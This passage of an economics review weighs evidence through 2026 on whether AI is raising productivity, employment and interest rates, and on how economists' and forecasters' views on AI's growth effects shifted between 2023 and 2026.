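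Executives think AI is already benefiting their companies. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed them for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that AI use is widespread but shallow. The reported gains are largest in high-skill services and finance, where they exceed 2%, according to Patria.cz's *Umělá inteligence jde zatím jen po povrchu*. Measured gains are smaller than executives perceive, perhaps because executives overestimate AI's benefits or because the benefits have not yet reached sales and output.

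### The rise in productivity growth

American productivity growth has risen in recent years. Carollo and colleagues think the rise is mostly due to causes other than AI, because it largely began before generative AI was widely used.

Soto and colleagues compare industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed industries, which include information, finance and professional services. But the differences between the three groups have been fairly steady over time. If AI were causing the faster growth, those differences should have widened after 2022.

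The rise in productivity in 2025 was also not very large. Mint reports an estimate of about 1.9%, well above the 1.0% a year that Aghion and Bunel give for 2008–17 but slightly below the long-run average of about 2%. Output grew by 2.2% while employment grew by only 0.1%, which seemed to suggest a large rise in output per worker, but output has outpaced employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950.

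Lower immigration may have contributed to the rise in output per worker. If nine workers produce $100 an hour each and a tenth produces $50, the average is $95. When the tenth leaves, the average rises to $100, although nobody has become better at their job. Investment also raises output per worker, and researchers at the San Francisco Fed found that underlying productivity gains were close to zero once they excluded its effect.

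Furman, who reads the same period a little more favourably, believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, though he calls the signs debatable and visible only "if you squint". Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chairman, is more hopeful about the future than about the existing data. He told a conference in November 2026 that AI could speed up the production of ideas and keep growth well above its long-run average. Carollo and colleagues also expect large and lasting productivity effects eventually, so they disagree with the optimists mostly about what has happened so far.

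The official figures could be missing part of the gain. Statisticians often estimate the output of a service from the money it brings in. If a law firm uses AI to halve the time a contract takes and halves its price, they may record a fall in output even though the firm produced just as many contracts. Soto and colleagues also point out that companies use AI to make other products, so its contribution may appear in industries far from the one that supplied it. These problems could plausibly hide a small effect, but they are less likely to hide a boom, since growth of 10% a year would be hard to overlook.

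### More code, but not nearly as many releases

AI's effects should appear first in programming, and two studies from 2026 found large increases in the amount of code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

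Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

The weak-link formula from Jones and Tonetti's model gives a possible explanation. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and programmers also have to decide what to build, check it and fix it. If the amount of code rises 2.8-fold while nothing else changes, and σ is 0.5, the number of releases rises by 30% (1 ÷ (0.36/2.8 + 0.64) ≈ 1.3). The 36% figure is believable, but it was chosen to fit the result, so the calculation does not test the model.

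Releases are not a perfect measure either. Each release could contain more improvements than before, and a company might write software for its own use without releasing it. Still, the study is a good reason not to measure productivity by the amount of code, including in estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign that AI is affecting employment is among people at the start of their careers. Karger and colleagues report that Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from ADP, which runs payroll for millions of American workers, and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers after generative AI became widely available. Carollo and colleagues cite a 16% fall relative to older people in the same jobs and workers in less exposed ones.

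The 13% fall is measured relative to a comparison group, so it doesn't mean that 13% of these workers lost their jobs. For example, if employment drops from 100 to 94 in the affected group and rises from 100 to 108 in the comparison group, the relative fall is 13% (94 ÷ 108 ≈ 0.87). Companies seem to have adjusted mostly by hiring fewer people rather than by laying workers off. Young workers may be especially vulnerable because they do more of the simple, standard tasks and know less about how their company works.

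Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar fall among young workers in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether their own employers had adopted AI. This seriously weakens the simplest explanation, that employers are replacing these workers with AI, because we would then expect the largest falls at the companies that use it most. Something else, such as weaker demand in the same occupations, could have reduced hiring whether or not a company had adopted AI. But AI could also have affected companies that don't use it, for example by taking away their customers, so the Danish result doesn't rule out a role for AI.

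Results for the economy as a whole are weaker still. Martha Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations has stayed broadly stable. In a 2026 study, Davis found that employment in highly exposed industries has lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages there have not fallen. If companies just needed fewer workers, that would normally push wages down too. Companies may be keeping experienced staff and paying them more, which would fit the fall in hiring of young people.

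Companies surveyed by the New York Fed were more likely to report retraining workers whose jobs AI might affect than laying them off. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, large firms expect AI to reduce their workforces, especially in finance and high-skill services, while smaller firms often expect it to help them grow slightly. Even if the 16% fall in employment among these young workers is real, it would barely affect total employment at this stage. If they made up 2% of the workforce, the fall would equal about 0.3% of all jobs.

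### What interest rates imply about future growth

Productivity statistics cover only past growth, but investors have money at stake on what happens next. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term interest rates should therefore reveal whether investors expect explosive growth. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge higher rates. Rates would also rise if people expected AI to kill everyone, since there would be little point in saving.

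In its simplest form, the relationship is:

real interest rate = ρ + θ × growth of consumption per person

The real interest rate is the rate after inflation. ρ measures people's impatience, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people become richer. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and θ at 1. With these values, growth of 1% a year implies a real interest rate of 2%, close to the actual rate in rich countries in 2023, and growth of 30% implies a rate of 31%. They support the link between growth and interest rates with data from several countries, where higher long-term real rates have tended to come before faster growth.

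Long-term real rates are still in the low single digits, so investors clearly don't regard explosive growth as certain. The test is much weaker against the view that explosive growth is merely possible. Suppose consumption per person grows by 1% a year, except that there is some chance of it jumping to 30% after ten years and staying there. With the same values for ρ and θ, the real interest rate on a 30-year bond would be:

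| Chance of explosive growth after ten years | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 4.4% |
| 100% | 20.5% |

The rate rises so slowly because the bond would still be valuable if the explosion didn't happen, and investors pay for that possibility. A 20% chance of an explosion, roughly the probability at which MacAskill's side of the bet with Moll becomes worth taking, adds less than one percentage point to the rate. Many other things can move interest rates by that much, including government borrowing, central-bank policy and demand for safe investments. The data-centre boom could too, because companies have to borrow for it whether or not it speeds up economic growth.

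In an earlier version of the argument, Chow and colleagues wrote that low interest rates mean either that powerful AI is probably decades away or that markets are badly underestimating it. A third possibility is that growth wouldn't reduce the desire to save. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If people expect AI to produce new medicines that they would pay a great deal for, they might save more to afford them. Chow and colleagues accept that valuable new products could break the link between growth and interest rates.

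### Falling yields and rising share prices

Investors seem to react to news about AI, though not in the direction the simple theory predicts. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds before and after each of 30 days between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields, the returns investors receive on the bonds, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

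In the simplest model, each release lowered investors' expectations of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points. If those changes were permanent, 30 releases would have lowered expected growth by about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe for an economy that normally grows by around 2%. The same falls could instead mean that investors saw less chance of an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or unlimited abundance, but it would be odd for good news about AI progress to make either less likely.

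Yields could also fall even if investors expect faster growth. Wealthy shareholders might receive most of the gains and save them, which would raise the price of safe bonds and lower their yields. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron in The Two Cents, also questions whether lower yields mean lower growth expectations. They have suggested that AI could improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. Björkegren found that yields fall when companies release proprietary models but rise when they release models anyone can download, so who gets the profits may matter. Andrews and Farboodi can't tell which explanation is right, so although their results are good evidence that investors take AI seriously, they show little about how much growth investors expect.

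Share prices are even harder to interpret. According to Furman, seven companies involved in the AI boom account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's release. Their value has more than tripled, while the rest of the market has risen by about half. Investors must expect large profits from these companies. But a company can profit without making the economy grow much faster, either by taking customers from competitors or by doing work that its clients used to pay employees to do.

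Stephen Brown of Capital Economics estimates that, to justify current investment, the major AI companies would need revenue of about $2 trillion by the early 2030s, which he considers very unlikely. That is about 6% of today's American GDP, and some of it would come from other countries. So investors could be right without the economy growing explosively. Faster growth could also hurt share prices by raising interest rates, which makes distant profits worth less today.

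### Which forecasts the evidence can test

Normal variation in productivity growth makes most of the published forecasts hard to test this early. Averaging over more years reduces the error from this variation, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of years. The table shows how many years of data it would take for AI's effect to be twice the remaining error, assuming that growth typically differs from its average by about one percentage point in any given year.

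| Extra labour productivity growth per year | Forecast of about this size | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | Acemoglu | 400 |
| 0.5 points | lower part of the OECD's range | 16 |
| 1 point | Aghion and Bunel | 4 |
| 1.5 points | Goldman Sachs | 2 |
| 10 points | Amodei | 1 |

The count starts only when AI has its full yearly effect, which none of these forecasters expected by 2025. A change in immigration or investment could also produce a false result. Comparisons between firms or industries might give an answer sooner.

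The American economy grew by 2.2% in 2025, which is evidence against models in which explosive growth should already have begun, such as Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation and GATE. Both could still be right about what happens after a later start.

The evidence so far doesn't rule out forecasts of rapid growth in the 2030s, because those forecasts depend on AI that companies didn't yet have or hadn't yet learned to use. It is also not yet enough to tell which of Anthropic's three scenarios is most accurate, or whether Acemoglu's forecast is more accurate than Goldman Sachs's.

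## How economists' views moved between 2023 and 2026

By 2026, economic data still couldn't show whether AI would speed up growth, but many economists were taking the technology more seriously. In April, *The New York Times* ran an article on the change, which the *Oman Observer* reprinted as *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*. Ezra Karger, an economist who worked on the survey of economists and AI experts, told the *Times* that his profession was "certainly taking AI seriously".

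Repeated polls of experts on similar questions show a smaller change in views than the headline suggests. Economists seem less sure than in 2023 that AI won't affect employment, but their answers about growth have barely changed. Several kinds of forecasters now expect AI to matter more.

### Growth polls in 2023 and 2025

The Clark Center, part of the University of Chicago's business school, polls prominent economists in the United States and Europe. Members rate their confidence in each vote, and votes are weighted by confidence, so a vote rated 8 counts four times as much as one rated 2. The 2023 figures below come from applying this weighting to the individual American votes in the Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth* and the European votes in its parallel poll. The Clark Center published the late 2025 totals itself.

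| AI will substantially raise growth in income per person | US, 2023 | US, 2025 | Europe, 2023 | Europe, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or strongly agree | 46% | 46% | 42% | 44% |
| Uncertain | 50% | 47% | 53% | 50% |
| Disagree or strongly disagree | 4% | 8% | 5% | 6% |

The results are almost identical, but the questions differed. In 2023, the Clark Center asked whether ten years of AI use would substantially raise growth "over the subsequent two decades", which Barry Eichengreen of Berkeley took to mean 2033 to 2053. The 2025 question was about the next ten years. If everyone had read the first question as Eichengreen did, the same level of agreement would mean that economists now expected the gains much sooner.

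Some of the economists polled clearly read the statement differently. Nicholas Bloom of Stanford strongly disagreed with it in 2023, partly because he thought ten years was far too short for any invention to change GDP. Eric Maskin of Harvard was uncertain because a large rise in growth might take longer than ten years. The polls are therefore only weak evidence that economists now expect AI to raise growth sooner than they used to.

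The panels' membership also changed. Ten of the 45 economists on the American panel in 2025 had not been on it in 2023, and six earlier members had left. Bloom, who cast the only European vote against in 2023, was no longer on the European panel. Among the 2023 voters who stayed on that panel, agreement was already 44% in 2023, so changes in membership could explain the entire two-point rise in Europe.

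"Substantial" is also vague enough to cover very different forecasts. In 2023, only eight of 38 American respondents agreed that AI would affect growth substantially more than the internet had. Antonio Fatás of the business school INSEAD wrote in the Clark Center's 2025 European poll that growth would probably rise, but not by much. An economist could go from expecting half a percentage point of extra growth to expecting three points and still give the same answer in both polls.

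*Artificial Intelligence and the Economy* (Ilzetzki and Jain, 2023) reports on another panel of European economists, polled in May 2023. Most thought AI would probably raise world growth to between 4 and 6% a year over the next decade, from an average of about 4%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that economists used to dismiss AI's effect on growth.

### More doubt about jobs

Most members of the same European panel thought AI was unlikely to affect employment in rich countries. Three years later, American economists were much less sure. In the Clark Center's May 2026 poll, *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?*, almost two-thirds were uncertain whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries within ten years. A quarter thought it wouldn't, and 9% thought it would.

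Different panels answered different questions, so the size of any change is unknown. If economists' views have changed, they seem to have moved from expecting no effect to being unsure, and few economists predict mass unemployment.

An economist could disagree with the 2026 poll's statement about unemployment and still expect millions of people to stop looking for work. In the poll's comments, Erik Hurst of Chicago points out that technologies which displace workers have historically lowered participation in the labour force instead of raising unemployment. James Stock of Harvard also thinks lower participation is more likely than higher unemployment.

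In the same poll of the American panel, 51% agreed that AI would reduce the earning potential of substantial numbers of highly skilled workers, and 13% disagreed.

Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, surveyed a panel of economists in mid-2026. Of those economists, 52% expected AI to be at least a mild drag on American employment over the next year, while 35% expected a net gain. Nearly all expected AI to raise productivity within three years, though 70% expected only a limited gain.

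### The same forecasters nine months apart

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a project, known as LEAP, that surveys the same people every month, so it can show whether they have changed their minds, which polls with changing members can't. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, people from industry, policy researchers and superforecasters. It therefore doesn't measure economists' opinions alone, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the economists and the other experts.

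In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. A technology of the decade, such as the credit card, scores 7, a technology of the century, such as electricity, scores 8, and a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, scores 9. The rise of humans scores 10.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times.

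| Average expected score for AI in 2040 | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The best evidence that people have changed their minds comes from asking the same respondents the same question twice, and it shows only a small change. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. Another 15% rose by more than a point, meaning they had become more impressed by AI, and 11% fell by more than a point.

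More of the experts now agree on a middle view. The share who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters now also choose this outcome most often, after most often choosing "technology of the decade" in 2025.

An expert can give AI a higher score without forecasting faster growth. Electricity scores 8 on this scale, yet American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year as electricity spread. An expert who used to compare AI with credit cards and now compares it with electricity could therefore still expect 2% growth.

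### Economists who moved and economists who didn't

In 2023 Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, was uncertain about AI's effect on growth and wrote that apparent breakthroughs in technology don't always raise measured productivity. By late 2025 he agreed that AI would substantially raise growth, and thought it more likely than not that productivity growth would rise by at least half a percentage point.

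Ricardo Reis of the London School of Economics was also uncertain in 2023, with a confidence of 9, because estimates of how quickly new technologies affect growth varied so widely. In 2025 he still stressed that uncertainty, but gave a range of 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth, which he called significant. Both men moved towards the estimates of Aghion and Bunel or the OECD, which are far below explosive growth.

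José Scheinkman of Columbia changed what he emphasised about AI's effect on jobs. In the Clark Center's 2023 poll on the labour market, he expected companies to adopt AI more slowly than the hype suggested, which would delay its effect on many skilled workers. In May 2026, he wrote that demand for workers entering the labour force had fallen in many sectors affected by AI.

Acemoglu has moved in more than one direction. He was uncertain on the growth question in 2023 and disagreed with the 2025 version, although its shorter deadline may explain the difference. His estimate of AI's effect on productivity has stayed about the same. In 2023, he wrote that the evidence so far did not show AI taking over the tasks of highly skilled people. In 2026, he called such evidence scant "outside of coding", an important exception. He had also expected higher education to remain mostly protected from AI,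 but by 2026 he thought AI was creating huge uncertainty about jobs that would affect education too.

Maskin's view has hardly changed. In 2023 he thought AI would eventually raise growth a great deal but that this might take more than ten years, and in the 2025 American poll he again considered the timing very uncertain. Steven Kaplan of Chicago Booth hasn't changed his mind about jobs either. In 2023 he pointed out that spreadsheets had increased the demand for financial analysts, and in 2026 he still expected higher productivity to bring more employment over time.

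In 2025, Chad Syverson of Chicago Booth expected substantial gains, but he joined the panel after the 2023 poll, so his vote added a new participant to the debate without showing that anyone had changed their mind. Several economists with much higher growth forecasts are not converts either. Korinek, for instance, had already published the largest of the moderate forecasts on Cunningham's list in 2023, with Baily and Brynjolfsson, though his views are more prominent now.

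### AI's progress against the survey's scenarios

By late 2026, AI had already reached some of the milestones that Karger and colleagues set in their three scenarios for the end of 2030.

In parts of mathematics, AI has shortened years of research to months or days, as the rapid scenario requires. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), a startup's AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, on the third day of a run. The moderate scenario may be harder to reach in this respect, because it requires automated laboratories to make rapid advances in solar cells, which depend on experiments that mathematics can't replace.

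In software, AI appears to have met the threshold for the slow scenario but not the moderate one. The slow scenario requires AI to complete half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day. METR measures how long a software task would take a person if a model can complete it 80% of the time. In May 2026, it put Anthropic's Mythos preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. A model that succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks should succeed on half of considerably longer ones, and newer models are better still. The moderate scenario requires AI to complete nearly all jobs that take five days. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on a test of whether a software project's maintainer would accept AI-written changes, which is far from nearly all.

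Physical work is furthest behind. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Even in the slow scenario, robots unload dishwashers in some homes, where every kitchen is different and objects aren't arranged for a machine.

The scenarios assume that these abilities improve together, but so far they have not. A respondent looking at AI in late 2026 could reasonably choose rapid progress for mathematics and slow progress for robots. This matters for growth because slow progress in physical work would probably limit it, while even difficult proofs add little to GDP by themselves.

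LEAP's participants also underestimated how soon software skills would improve. When the spring 2026 survey opened, METR's best result was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Mythos result, which arrived before the survey closed, was already more than four-fifths of the way from 1.5 to 3.4 hours. Yet the median expert gave only a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, which would take fewer than one and a half doublings from the Mythos result. The median superforecaster expected it in 2028.

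People who specialise in forecasting AI have shortened their timelines far more than economists have. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of the update's forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. Previously, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

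AI researchers made these forecasts about technology, so they don't show a change in economists' views. The forecasts still differ greatly from LEAP's. LEAP's median expert gives an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and if so, expects this in 2050. LEAP's definition covers at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The six months between the surveys, in a year of fast progress, could explain only a small part of the gap of more than twenty years.

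### What might have changed economists' minds

Faster progress in AI is the simplest explanation for the rise in LEAP's scores. Superforecasters had the lower scores of the two specialist groups and moved the most, as one would expect if their earlier forecasts had been too cautious. But the Clark Center last polled economists about growth in late 2025, before many of the largest advances, so its results can't show how the systems of 2026 affected economists' expectations.

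Wider use of AI is a weaker explanation for that period, because the data on adoption were mixed. With its 2025 growth poll, the Clark Center cited an estimate from *The Economist*, based on Census Bureau data, that the share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point to 11%. McKinsey found that 88% of organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of their business, up from 78% a year earlier, but only about a third had begun to expand its use across the company. AI companies' commercial prospects may have impressed some economists. Peter Klenow of Stanford, who was uncertain in 2023, commented in 2025 that stock market investors seemed to expect faster growth. In his response, Acemoglu said that the applications needed for substantial growth did not exist yet.

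The early evidence on employment probably did more to change views about jobs, and Scheinkman referred to it directly, but economists disagree about what it shows. In May 2026, Anil Kashyap of Chicago Booth wrote that unemployment did not seem to be rising, and Syverson saw no sign in the early research that AI was lowering the earnings of highly skilled workers. According to Semafor's summary of the *New York Times* article, many economists blame high interest rates for rising graduate unemployment. Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, counts five competing ways of measuring which jobs AI affects, each with different results.

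New growth models can't explain much of the change in economists' views by 2025. The best-known work in this debate on research feedback and weak links appeared in 2026, and Davidson had already made the basic argument for explosive growth in 2021. Reis cited "useful models" as one reason for his new estimate, along with the speed of adoption and gains at individual firms, but his range of 0.6 to 1.3 points suggests he meant models of gradual adoption.

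AI companies have probably had more influence on which questions economists study, and how much attention the answers receive, than on economists' views. Anthropic's scenarios, for example, added the possibility of almost 12% unemployment to a debate that had mostly been about productivity. Economists who take jobs at AI companies could adopt their employers' views, or companies could hire economists who already share them, but the few prominent cases don't fit either explanation well. The work of Charles Jones, now at Anthropic, and Imas, at Google DeepMind, points to slower growth than many AI insiders expect, and Korinek studied the effects of full automation long before he worked on Anthropic's scenarios.

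### Why growth forecasts have barely moved

Economists can become much more confident in rapid AI progress without changing their growth forecasts much. The table shows how their overall growth forecast changes as the rapid scenario becomes more likely and the relative odds of the other two stay the same. It uses their forecasts for each scenario in the survey by Karger and colleagues.

| Chance of rapid progress | Average growth forecast, 2025–29 |
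|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 14% (economists' average) | 2.5% |
| 20% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 3.3% |

Doubling the chance of capable AI from 10% to 20% adds only 0.1 points to forecast growth, which disappears if respondents round to the nearest half point. That fits the unchanged median in the February 2026 panel. Economists' central forecasts would rise sharply only if they changed their minds about the effect of capable AI on an economy.

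Published forecasts have moved somewhat more. Goldman Sachs raised its long-term forecast for American growth by 0.75 points, and OECD economists raised the top of their range for AI's yearly effect on TFP by 0.3 points. These revisions are meaningful for ordinary economic forecasts, but small compared with the gap between either institution's forecast and Amodei's.

Median forecasts can also hide changes in the odds of extreme outcomes. Suppose an economist sees a 10% chance of 15% growth and otherwise expects 2.5%. Her median forecast is 2.5% and her average is 3.75%. If she raises the chance of 15% growth to 30%, her average rises to 6.25% but her median stays at 2.5%, so a survey that reports only medians would show no change.

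Economists may now take explosive growth much more seriously, but there is little evidence that they do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports on the LEAP survey of June and July 2026, which asked about high growth. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects growth of 5% in advanced economies in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%.

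The central figure is close to the 5.3% that AI experts gave Karger and colleagues a few months earlier for the United States in the late 2040s, so it shows no upward shift. The one-in-ten chance applies only if AI progress is rapid. AI experts in the earlier survey gave that scenario a 16% chance on average, so it would contribute 1.6 percentage points to the overall chance of such growth. The possibility that AI becomes equally capable after 2030 would add to this, but the total would have to be many times higher to approach the 20% at which MacAskill's side of the bet with Moll breaks even.

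LEAP's scores for AI's importance have risen, and by spring 2026 experts gave an 11% chance that AI would be as important by 2040 as the rise of humans. Such a change might cause explosive growth, or it might bring benefits that GDP doesn't measure, such as longer lives. In the summer survey, experts expected Americans born in 2100 to live to 95 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. None of these surveys asked the same economists twice for the chance of growth above 10%, so they don't show whether individual economists have changed their minds about explosive growth.
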